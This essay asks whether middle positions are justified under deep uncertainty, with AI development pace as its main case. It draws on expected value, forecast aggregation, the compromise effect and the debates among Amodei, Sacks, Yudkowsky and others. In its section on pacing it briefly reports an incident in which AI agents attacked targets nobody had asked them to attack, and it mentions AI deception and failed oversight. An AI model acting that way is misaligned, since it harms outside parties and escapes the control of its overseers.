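# Is the Moderate Middle Position Justified When Catastrophic Risk Is Deeply Uncertain?

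## What a middle position is, and the range of views on AI development

A middle position is a view or policy held at least partly because it lies between two opposed ones. Two neighbours who disagree about where a fence belongs put it halfway, and a wage negotiator who hears 2% and 6% settles on 4%. This habit usually does little damage, but it matters more when the dispute is about a technology that some people expect to end civilisation. One camp warns that AI may kill everyone, and another calls the fear baseless. Onlookers decide that both are extreme, and many of them conclude that the sensible policy must lie in between.

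The main current example is the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) development, where full speed, slowing, pausing and banning all have defenders as of December 2026. In January of that year Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. He asked readers to avoid "doomerism", including thinking about the risks "in a quasi-religious way", and also called it absurd to shrug and say "Nothing to worry about here!" The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this "asymmetric bothsidesism". Mowshowitz thinks the evidence heavily favors the worried side, so criticizing both camps makes a lopsided question look balanced. Amodei's essay also gives reasons for taking the risks seriously that don't depend on whether either camp has exaggerated.

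### Middle beliefs and middle actions

A middle belief is a probability between two rival estimates. For example, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, halfway between certainty of survival and certainty of death. A middle action is a policy between two rival policies, such as a one-year delay when some people want no delay and others want ten years.

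A moderate chance of disaster doesn't by itself justify moderate measures, though people easily infer one from the other. Someone who accepted Irving's figure of 50% would still have to ask how much of the danger a moderate measure would remove and what we would give up by adopting it.

A small sum makes the gap visible. Suppose a town of 500 houses lies below an old dam. One engineer puts the chance that the dam fails within ten years at 2%, another puts it at 38%, and the council settles on 20%. Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so leaving the dam alone has an expected value of

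0.2 × (−500) + 0.8 × 0 = −100 houses.

Replacing the dam costs as much as 60 houses and removes the danger, for a total of −60. The council should therefore replace the whole dam, the most drastic option, even though it holds a middle belief. If replacement cost as much as 150 houses, the council should do nothing, given the same belief.

A third option is to seal half the cracks, at a cost of 30 houses. If water escapes through the remaining cracks instead, the chance of failure stays at 20% and the total is −30 − 100 = −130, worse than doing nothing or replacing the dam. If the sealed cracks were the dangerous ones and the chance drops to 5%, the total is −30 − 25 = −55, and the half-repair is the best choice available, even though it is at the same place on the scale in both cases.

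People can defend an intermediate policy on its merits or by its position between the alternatives. A council member who defends the half-repair on its merits points to the 5%. One who defends it by its position points out that some residents want nothing done and others want a new dam. If a third engineer then proposes evacuating the town, the 5% is as good a reason for the half-repair as before, but the member who chose it as the midpoint now has a different midpoint to defend.

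Real arguments for a middle position tend to combine objections to the extremes with reasons for the position itself. Describing Anthropic's founding outlook in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. He added, "We have sought a middle way." These objections rule out the extremes but leave open everything from a delay of a few weeks to one of several decades, so a particular speed needs a further argument. Amodei gives one that defends his position on its merits and would hold even if no one had ever asked for a ban. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and studying them for clues about dangerous AI would have been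 like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models, he says, are informative enough that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The dam's chance of failure likewise depends on what the council does. It is 20% if the council leaves the dam alone, 5% after a good half-repair and zero after replacement. An expected-value calculation therefore needs a separate probability for each policy. A single figure for "the chance that AI kills everyone" combines the danger of the technology with a guess about how other people will handle it, so two people who share a middle belief of 50% may disagree completely about how a slowdown would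 affect that probability.

### Deep uncertainty and irreversible harm

The council at least had a probability to work with. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations where people can calculate the odds or estimate them from a long record, and "uncertainty" for those where they can do neither. One of his examples of risk was the champagne trade. A producer cannot tell which bottles will burst, but knows from experience roughly what share will, and treats the loss as an ordinary cost. A producer making a one-off decision has no such record from which to estimate the odds.

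Policy analysts later widened the idea. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation defined deep uncertainty as the situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. Under this definition, uncertainty can be deep even when each party is sure of its own answer, as long as the parties disagree.

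Disputes about AI involve probabilities, how the system works, and values. On the probabilities, Irving's 50% contrasts with the view of David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks suggested that fears of AI harming people are overblown and said, "I think this is becoming a panic." On how the system works, Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting them very small will take many years of slowdown, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to make a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) do what people want. On values, people differ over how to weigh a cure that arrives ten years late against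 a danger to everyone alive. Splitting the difference on the probability would not resolve the other two disagreements.

Harms also differ in whether anyone can repair them. The town could pay to rebuild its houses. An irreversible harm is one that nobody can ever undo, such as the deaths of the people inside. The distinction matters most when people are unsure, because they can still correct a reversible mistake once they notice it.

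Developing AI too quickly or too slowly can both cause irreversible losses. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and slower AI progress would probably mean more deaths of that kind. After those deaths, medical research would continue and help later patients, whereas human extinction would end the research and leave no one to help. One of the main disagreements in the debate is whether a long halt to AI could itself become permanent.

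### The policies on offer in December 2026

The most direct argument for fast development comes from *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. It argues that never developing superintelligence would be a worse fate than a moderate risk of extinction. wolajacy attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the steady long-run improvement in computer chips, and to a surge of investment that depends on momentum and market sentiment. Once lost, that momentum will be hard to restore, so "a pause probably equals an AI winter", meaning a long collapse of interest and money that people may be unable to reverse.

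Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, had argued the opposite three weeks earlier. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) writes that she thinks there is little risk that a society that stopped AI would fail to restart it for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. She says the "sophisticated and worldly position" among people she meets is to be very concerned about over-regulation, but she considers the stakes of over-regulating minuscule beside those of doing too little. Part of wolajacy's own reasoning supports her. If Moore's law holds in the long run, lost investment alone causes a long delay, and concluding "never" requires the further premise that a pause would become permanent.

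Sacks objects to pacing on different grounds. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down whenever they liked, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. But he opposed giving them an exemption from antitrust law, which he said would let them "form a cartel", or an approval process that would override product liability, the rule that makes companies pay for the harm their products do. When Amodei proposed legislation on 30 November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", arguing that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs but startups could not, and that the scheme would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give safety advocates' long-standing reply that small models are also a concern, especially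 ones that anybody can download and strip of their safeguards.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Amodei's stated aim is to give safety work time to keep up, and he says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two developments persuaded him. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. His September plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The November essay turned to legislation. Among other things, Amodei wants government to have the power to block dangerous training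 runs, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly stronger model to improve the next one. He still considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

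Other industry leaders have moved in a similar direction without endorsing the same plan. VandeHei and Allen report that on the day Amodei's second essay came out, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip humans, with laboratories proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said that week that "there is no path forward without regulation." Pacing also has a defender among accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as it can. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." People who accept this reasoning can support a slowdown because they expect it to speed up progress, without seeing it as a concession.

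Members of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, want a pause followed by negotiation. One of them, Eli Lifland, would halt AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard for an international slowdown deal. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. The group's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a course in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's Thomas Larsen described development spread over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The pause is therefore a first step, and most of the delay would come from the slow, verified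 progress afterwards.

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) distinguishes several policies that are all called a "pause". One is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. Another is a mutual pause among the leading safety-minded companies, which would last only as long as their joint lead over the nearest rival, perhaps two months or six. They would use that lead for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and release their own superintelligence at the last possible moment. A third is a unilateral pause, in which one company stops whether or not anyone follows. Alexander opposes SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") because it includes no plan for what happens if the race continues. He favors working for the global pause and keeping the mutual one in reserve.

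Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the slow end of the range. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for two decades. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues for an international ban on building superintelligence, with no fixed end. Countries in the treaty would gather the world's advanced computing into places they can monitor, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest supervising even a cluster of more than about eight of the top chips of 2024. They respond to the objection that a ban would prevent AI from saving lives in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's website. They say that the dice are "dramatically loaded against us", and that someone who cared only about the sick and dying would do better to bet on other methods, including brain preservation. They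 add that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for the chance of a cure.

### Which policy counts as the middle

Pacing is the middle policy if the ends are racing and pausing. This is roughly how Amodei frames the choice, with companies that build too fast on one side and people who would stop or pause on the other. If the slow end is a ban instead, pausing becomes the middle policy. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Many in the industry considered that an extreme demand. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He responded in TIME with an essay titled *Pausing AI Developments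 Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, though he allowed that six months would be better than nothing. The same pause could seem extreme or inadequate depending on the alternatives considered, without any change in the facts about AI.

Measuring positions in numbers does not settle where the middle is either. Racing involves no deliberate delay and *AI 2040* involves ten years of it, so the midpoint between them is five years. But a ban has no fixed end, so there is no midpoint between racing and a ban. People also care about scales other than delay. On the scale of how much the law should compel, Sacks can claim to be moderate too, because his advice that companies slow down if they wish and ask for nothing in return lies between no slowdown and the mandatory one that Amodei wants.

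Criticism from both sides is also poor evidence that a policy is balanced, because every policy except the two most extreme has critics on both sides. Sacks criticized Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture," while Lifland called it "a step in the right direction, but not far enough." A pause draws criticism from both sides too, since wolajacy thinks it would throw away the best chance humanity will get and Yudkowsky thinks it falls short.

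The ends of the range also move over time. Alexander recalls that until about 2023, people worried about AI risk mostly thought a global pause was unachievable, and their conventional plan was to prepare for a race in which careful companies use up whatever lead they have. By October 2026, he writes, newer members of the same community either had never heard of that plan or thought it was an accelerationist plot.

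## Does lying between two extremes make a view more likely to be true?

The argument to moderation is the inference that a view is true, or probably true, because it lies between two opposed ones. This inference is logically invalid. Geologists put the age of the Earth at about 4.54 billion years and some creationists put it at about 6,000, but no evidence supports the midpoint of roughly 2.27 billion. Still, many logically invalid inferences are decent rules of thumb. If one witness says a car was doing 40 miles an hour and another says 60, most people will guess 50, and on average they will be more accurate than someone who picks one witness at random. A middle position can therefore sometimes be evidence, and it is important to know when.

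Someone can call both sides of a debate extreme without arguing for moderation. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) complain that extreme optimism and extreme pessimism have polarized the AI debate. They think both camps wrongly treat superintelligence as bound to arrive, and they would rather regulators worked on corporate power, basic rights and harms that people can already document. Their position rejects an assumption the two camps share, rather than recommending a moderate level of hope and fear between them. Whether they are right depends on their reasons for doubting that assumption, and calling the camps extreme adds nothing to those reasons.

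### When averages do better than individuals

In *Vox Populi* (1907), the statistician Francis Galton examined 787 entries in a contest at a Plymouth livestock fair to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, and the actual weight was 1,198.

The crowd did well because its errors were scattered. When errors are independent and don't tend to be too high or too low, they mostly cancel in the average. If individual guesses typically miss by σ, the average of n such guesses typically misses by σ/√n. When a hundred people are each off by about 10 pounds, their average is therefore off by about 1 pound.

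Averaging only two estimates cancels less error, but a weaker result holds whether or not the errors are independent. The squared error of the midpoint equals the average of the two squared errors, minus the square of half the gap between the estimates. If the car was really doing 47, the witnesses are wrong by 7 and 13. The average of their squared errors is 109 and half the gap is 10, so the midpoint's squared error is 109 − 100 = 9, and the midpoint is wrong by 3. Because the subtracted term is never negative, the midpoint's squared error is never larger than the average squared error from choosing a witness at random.

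If one witness says a car was doing 40 and another says 60, the midpoint of 50 can easily be less accurate than the better guess. If the car was doing 70, the midpoint is off by 20 and the second witness by only 10. The midpoint is closer to the truth than both guesses only when the true speed lies in the middle half of the gap, between 45 and 55. Averaging is therefore a good policy only for someone who can't tell which witness is more reliable.

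### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have debated how equally reliable people should respond when they disagree. On the equal-weight view, which Adam Elga set out in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. David Christensen defended a similar view in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), using the example of a restaurant bill. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. One does the sum in her head and becomes confident that each owes $43, while another, who is just as good at arithmetic, becomes confident that it's $45. Christensen thinks both should then be about as confident in $43 as in $45.

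Neither person should conclude that the share is $44, which both calculations rule out. They should divide their confidence between the two original answers. Similarly, someone who can't decide between "superintelligence will be easy to control" and "superintelligence will kill everyone" has no reason to expect that it will kill half of us.

Thomas Kelly objected in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that the equal-weight view throws away the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person reasons well and arrives at 20%, and the other reasons badly and arrives at 80%. Under equal weight, both should move to 50%, however good the first person's reasoning was. Kelly accepts that a peer's disagreement is some evidence of error, but thinks people should add it to the original evidence rather than replace that evidence. Defenders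 of equal weight reply that the careful reasoner can't tell from her own point of view that she is the careful one. Many able philosophers also reject the equal-weight view, so, as Elga later acknowledged, anyone who applies it consistently should lose a good deal of confidence in it.

Elga's own limit on the equal-weight view matters more for disputes that involve many related questions, like the one over AI. He considers two people who disagree about abortion and about many related moral and factual questions. Each already has reason to think the other unreliable on the subject, so neither has to treat the other as equally reliable. David Sacks and Eliezer Yudkowsky are in a similar position. They disagree about how dangerous AI systems are, what companies will do and how far to trust governments, so the equal-weight view gives neither of them much reason to move. A bystander with no opinion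 on any of those questions has more reason to average the two views, though that reason weakens once one side's arguments start to look better.

### How averages go wrong

Galton's fairgoers had no motive to exaggerate, because the prize went to the closest guess, but people in a policy dispute often do. If Ann believes a risk is 20% and expects her audience to average her figure with Bob's 2%, she has to announce 38% to bring the audience to 20%. Bob can also misstate his figure to shift the average. The average then reflects the speakers' tactics as much as the risk.

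A single newcomer can also move the average a long way, and how far depends on the averaging method. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds to the arithmetic mean of probabilities. It converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n forecasts, and converts the result back to a probability. Suppose two people put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and 90%, and a third joins them at 99%. The arithmetic mean is about 64%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 72%. If the third person instead says 99.9999%, the figure that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given for the chance of AI doom, the arithmetic mean is still about 64%, but the geometric mean of odds rises to about 98%.

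Errors can also share a cause. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates typically misses by

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

which never falls below σ√ρ however many people join in. With a correlation of 0.5, the hundred guessers who were each off by 10 pounds are together off by about 7 pounds, instead of 1. People who estimate the danger of AI read many of the same essays and talk to one another, so a hundred of them may know little more than five.

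One error that people share pulls their estimates toward the middle. People are known to give estimates too close to a number they have just considered. For example, someone who has just thought about 15 pounds will tend to underestimate the weight of a giraffe. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes that uncertain people dislike making extreme judgments, so they stop adjusting too early. If that is right, some of the estimates that go into an average are already biased toward whatever seemed normal to the people who made them, and averaging can't remove a bias they share.

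The middle position can also mislead when one side knows more than the other. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002, using a random sample of 636 articles. About 53% of the relevant articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations could account for all of it. About 35% presented both views but emphasized the human contribution, as most climate scientists did. Around 6% covered only the human contribution, and another 6% or so mainly cast doubt on it. Reporters who gave the two views equal attention were following a norm of fairness, but they created a false balance. Readers who split the difference came away with a view that hardly any climate scientist would have accepted.

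The lesson doesn't carry over to AI unchanged, because AI researchers have reached no such agreement. In a survey Katja Grace ran, the median AI researcher put the risk at about 5 to 10%. Giving equal time to "the fear is baseless" and "we are almost certainly going to die" would misrepresent the field in both directions. Mowshowitz, who complains of "asymmetric bothsidesism", is claiming that the evidence is lopsided, and people can only check that by looking at the evidence.

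Averaged forecasts are often too close to 50% as well. Suppose two doctors each start out thinking that a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. Each runs a different test that multiplies the odds by 4, so each arrives at 80%, and their average is also 80%. But a doctor who had seen both results would multiply the odds by 16 and arrive at 94%. Each doctor's estimate is reasonable given one test result, but averaging the estimates doesn't combine the evidence from both tests.

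Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) described this effect in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Their other reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. A forecaster who should say 98% can be at most 2 points too high but many more points too low, so random errors pull the average toward 50%. The remedy is to move the average away from 50%. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, did this by taking the geometric mean of the odds and raising it to a power. They tested the method on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it beat several widely used ways of averaging.

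The push outward makes sense only to the extent that the forecasters know different things. If both doctors had read the same test result, 80% would be the right answer. People share much of their evidence about AI, and nobody knows how strong the push should be in that case. There is also no record of past civilizations to estimate it from.

### Two estimates and one threshold

One person puts the chance that a technology causes a catastrophe at 2%, and another puts it at 90%. Serious people do disagree this widely about AI. The ordinary average of the two estimates is 46%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 30%. The odds are 1 to 49 and 9 to 1, which multiply to 9/49. The square root is 3/7, or odds of 3 to 7, which is a probability of 30%.

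Now suppose a measure would remove the danger and is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 5%. It's worth taking at both 46% and 30%. It's still worth taking if we push the 30% outward by squaring its odds of 3/7, which gives odds of 9/49, or a risk of about 16%. The person who began at 2% would have rejected the measure, and the person at 90% would have adopted it. Someone with any of these middle estimates should adopt all of it, not half. The middle belief leads to one of the two extreme actions, as it did for the council with the old dam.

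The two estimates don't need equal weight for the average to exceed the 5% threshold. Ordinary averaging gives 5.5% even if the 90% estimate gets only 4% of the weight and the 2% estimate gets the other 96%. With the geometric mean of odds, the 90% estimate needs about 16% of the weight to bring the result above 5%. So a person can think the pessimists are very probably wrong and still have reason to do what they ask, provided that the threshold is as low as 5% and the measure works. If the threshold were 40%, the decision would depend on which average was used, even with equal weights, and forecasters still disagree about which is better.

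### Why the middle option attracts people

If a middle position is unreliable evidence of truth, something else must explain its appeal. Part of the explanation is the compromise effect, studied by consumer researchers since the 1980s, in which people choose an option more often when it lies between more extreme ones.

In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) asked 372 students in marketing courses to choose among products described by two attributes, and gave different students different sets. The calculators, for example, ranged from 8 functions with a 1% chance of needing repair in the first two years to 40 functions with a 9% chance. In sets of three, 26% of students chose the calculator with 16 functions when it was at the end and 48% chose it when it was in the middle. Across five kinds of product, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle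 one, a statistically significant difference in 9 of 11 cases.

The battery question is the cleanest test because the students chose between the same two batteries each time. The questionnaire also described a third battery that was unavailable, and its battery life affected which of the other two looked like a compromise. When it had a shorter life than the others, 66% chose the 12-hour battery over the 14-hour one. When it had a longer life, 40% did.

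Simonson suspected that people choose the middle because it's easier to defend. He told some students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification, and promised others confidentiality. In a pilot with 147 students, the preference for the middle was stronger among those who expected to explain themselves. In the larger study, the difference between the groups was only 2.6 points and not significant. So a wish to look reasonable may contribute, but students preferred the middle even when their choices were confidential.

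Simonson and the psychologist Amos Tversky reported 22 experiments in *Choice in Context* (1992), the best known of which used Minolta cameras from a store catalog. Of 106 people who chose between a $169.99 camera and a $239.99 one, half took each. When another 115 people could also choose a $469.99 model, the shares were 22%, 57% and 21%, from cheapest to most expensive. If each shopper simply has a value for each camera and buys the one they value most, adding a third camera can't bring the second any customers, yet the second camera's share rose.

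They explained this by supposing that people give disadvantages more weight than equal advantages. The cheapest camera is much worse than the best one, and the best is much more expensive than the cheapest, but the middle one is only a little worse than the best and a little more expensive than the cheapest.

But people don't always avoid both extremes. In the same work, people choosing between a $39.99 cassette player and a $149.99 one split 51% to 49%. When the researchers added a $64.99 player, 48% chose it, 43% chose the most expensive, and 9% chose the cheapest. Simonson and Tversky call this pattern polarization. They speculate that people treat quality as the purpose of a purchase and price as only a means, so they avoid the lowest quality more than the highest price. If something similar happens with policies, which extreme people avoid depends largely on what they think the policy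 is for. Someone who thinks the purpose of AI policy is safety might avoid the weakest measure more than the strongest.

People's tendency to choose middle options holds up well on the whole. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha, 2016) combined 142 experimental observations and found that people choose middle options significantly more often than others. The size of the effect varied a great deal with study design. It tended to be weaker when people traded off price against quality, and stronger when attributes were non-numeric or options were compared on more dimensions. AI policies have many dimensions and few numbers, which gives some reason to expect a strong effect there, though the people in these studies were choosing products. The effect also appears when people choose among gambles. *Measuring and controlling for the compromise effect when estimating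 risk preference parameters* (Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) gave 550 participants lists of lotteries and found that their apparent taste for risk changed depending on which options were in the middle.

Another explanation makes choosing the middle option look more reasonable. *Extending Compromise Models* summarizes a proposal that shoppers are unsure what they want but know roughly how they compare with other people, so they use the range on sale to guess what other people want. For example, a man of average build who has forgotten his jacket size does well to pick the medium. The middle size is informative in this case because the shop stocked its shelves to fit its customers.

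Simonson and Tversky partly answered this by repeating the camera experiment after showing everyone the same five cameras, so that both groups knew what was on the market. The effect remained. The jacket example also shows that the inference would work in politics only if somebody had arranged the options around the right answer. Nobody did that with AI policies, which advocates proposed because they believed in them or hoped to move the debate. Activists sometimes propose something drastic so that the policy they want will look central. A longer list of options doesn't solve the problem. *Seemingly More Extreme*, which describes nine studies with 9,671 participants, reports that people choose objectively more extreme options from larger sets, because an option seems less extreme when there are others near it.

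### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

Some people reach a calm view of AI by claiming that nobody can know what it will do, rather than by averaging estimates. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) says that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels foresaw what they would bring, and that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely. He also thinks argument misleads people by making them gloomier the longer they argue about the future, because it's easier to describe how a world ends than how a complicated one holds together. He concludes that "we should take the plunge."

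Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to conclude directly from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it'll be fine". He couldn't find a strong version of the argument, so he constructed three possible versions and argued against each.

One version of the argument is that things rarely kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume that AI won't. Alexander asks the reader to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would conclude that it's safe just because they had no idea what it would do. The argument also depends on which past cases we count, and people can't agree on that. About a hundred major inventions since the start of farming haven't wiped us out, which suggests a rate near 0%. But by his count, a more intelligent successor to some human ancestor has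 appeared about a dozen times and wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests 100%.

Another version counts scenarios. If a hundred things could happen and extinction is one of them, its chance is supposedly 1%. Alexander points out that anyone could lower the estimated chance of an alien attack this way by inventing more stories about friendly aliens. There's a related slip in Cowen's claim that every specific scenario is unlikely, which can be true even when a broad class of scenarios is likely. If a hundred detailed futures have a 1% chance each, and humanity dies out in thirty of them, the chance of extinction is 30%.

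The third version treats a danger as impossible until someone proves it is real. Alexander recalls doctors who, early in the coronavirus outbreak, took the absence of studies on human transmission as a reason to relax. When he wrote this, he put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, and he complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" sounded like an estimate without giving one.

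His reply skips the best part of the essay. Cowen himself raises the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answers that we have no familiar, safe option to stay with, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending with or without AI. This argument avoids the safe uncertainty fallacy because it compares two uncertain futures and doesn't need AI to be safe. But it does need reasons to think that going ahead is the better of the two, and here Cowen stops being agnostic. He expects immense benefits, thinks AI could extend American dominance, and says that no international cooperation is on the table. These are forecasts about a radical technology, of the sort he has just said nobody is good at making. A commenter under Mowshowitz's *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable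 turn in human history* pointed out that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

### From ignorance to 50%

If uncertainty moves everyone's estimates away from the extremes, they need somewhere to stop, and the obvious place is 50%. Alexander recommends 50% for a statement a person knows nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic", though he doesn't use this rule for AI, where he thinks he knows something. But the same state of ignorance supports many different numbers, depending on how a person divides up the possibilities.

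Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, uses an example from the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who described four layers of safety between humanity and destruction by AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying us. Or people might reliably detect and disable systems without such goals. Someone who knows nothing might give each layer a 50% chance of failing if the earlier ones have failed, so the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

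But some methods of oversight rely on well-behaved AI systems, and those can't work if the third layer has already failed. If half the methods do, oversight fails 75% of the time instead of 50%, and the total rises. There may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of, and adding each one to the estimate halves the total. The first row below applies the 50% rule to the whole question, and the other rows are Grossi's.

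| How a person divides the possibilities | Chance of doom |
|---|---|
| One question: does AI destroy humanity or not? | 50% |
| Four layers, each with an even chance of failing | 6.25% |
| The same, but half of oversight methods need well-behaved AI | 9.4% |
| The same, but a third need well-behaved AI and a third need a ban | 10.4% |
| Four layers, plus one for unknown ways to survive | 3.1% |
| Four layers, plus four unknown ways to survive | 0.39% |

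The largest figure in the table is 128 times the smallest, though nobody in the table has learned anything about AI. With the 5% threshold from the earlier example, a wholly ignorant person would adopt or reject the measure depending on how they had drawn up the list. A probability of 50% is therefore no more neutral than one of 6%. Some decision theorists respond to this problem by using a set of probabilities instead of a single number.

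### Whether moderates see more clearly

Another defense of moderation concerns the people who hold moderate views. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025) compares two groups who worry about extinction from AI. Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI safer. He uses "radicals" for people who campaign for burdensome restrictions, as Yudkowsky's institute does, and "moderates" for people who, like him, look for precautions that take little money or effort and try to persuade AI companies to adopt them.

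He thinks the moderates' daily work is better for their judgment, mainly because of their audience. Company staff know the subject, so they notice bluffing and challenge weak steps in an argument. They often have something to teach him, and he can make a specific request and see whether anyone acts on it. Campaigners mostly address politicians and a public who know little about AI, and the need to hold their attention rewards confidence and slogans. He adds that this is not a strong reason to believe moderates are right about strategy, and that working inside a company has its own risks.

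Shlegeris's claim is more careful than the argument to moderation, and it is about middle actions, not middle beliefs. He himself describes AI companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world". The claim is weak because company staff can correct only some kinds of mistake. They know what a precaution would cost and whether engineers would put up with it, but like everyone else, they have no experience of what a superintelligence would do. One commenter compared the argument to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, and pointed out that most of the listed advantages apply even more strongly to working as a physicist.

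Yudkowsky replied beneath the post that moderates are "selected to believe nice-sounding moderate things". He thinks people who follow the evidence somewhere uncomfortable stop being welcome in the moderate group, so its members end up agreeing. If he is right, their errors share a cause, and averaging their opinions won't remove the shared error. He gave two examples from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI by comparison with the human brain and with evolution, and gave a median arrival date of around 2050. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%.

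He got some details wrong. He dated Cotra's report to 2021, and he said Carlsmith gave only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build AI agents. Carlsmith's 80% was for strong incentives to build a narrower and more demanding kind of system. Other commenters corrected him, and he accepted the corrections.

The forecasts have done poorly so far, though 2050 and 2070 are still far off. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and by 2026 the AI Futures Project was treating 2030 as the date for superintelligence if nobody slows down. Carlsmith raised his 5% estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Both revisions moved toward Yudkowsky's view. He wrote in 2021 that his own median was well before 2050, so this isn't only hindsight. But Cotra's report had wide error bars, with roughly a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. One commenter read Yudkowsky's 2021 remark as a median of about 2040.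 On that reading, Cotra gave 25% and Yudkowsky 50% for the same date, which is not a large gap for a question like this.

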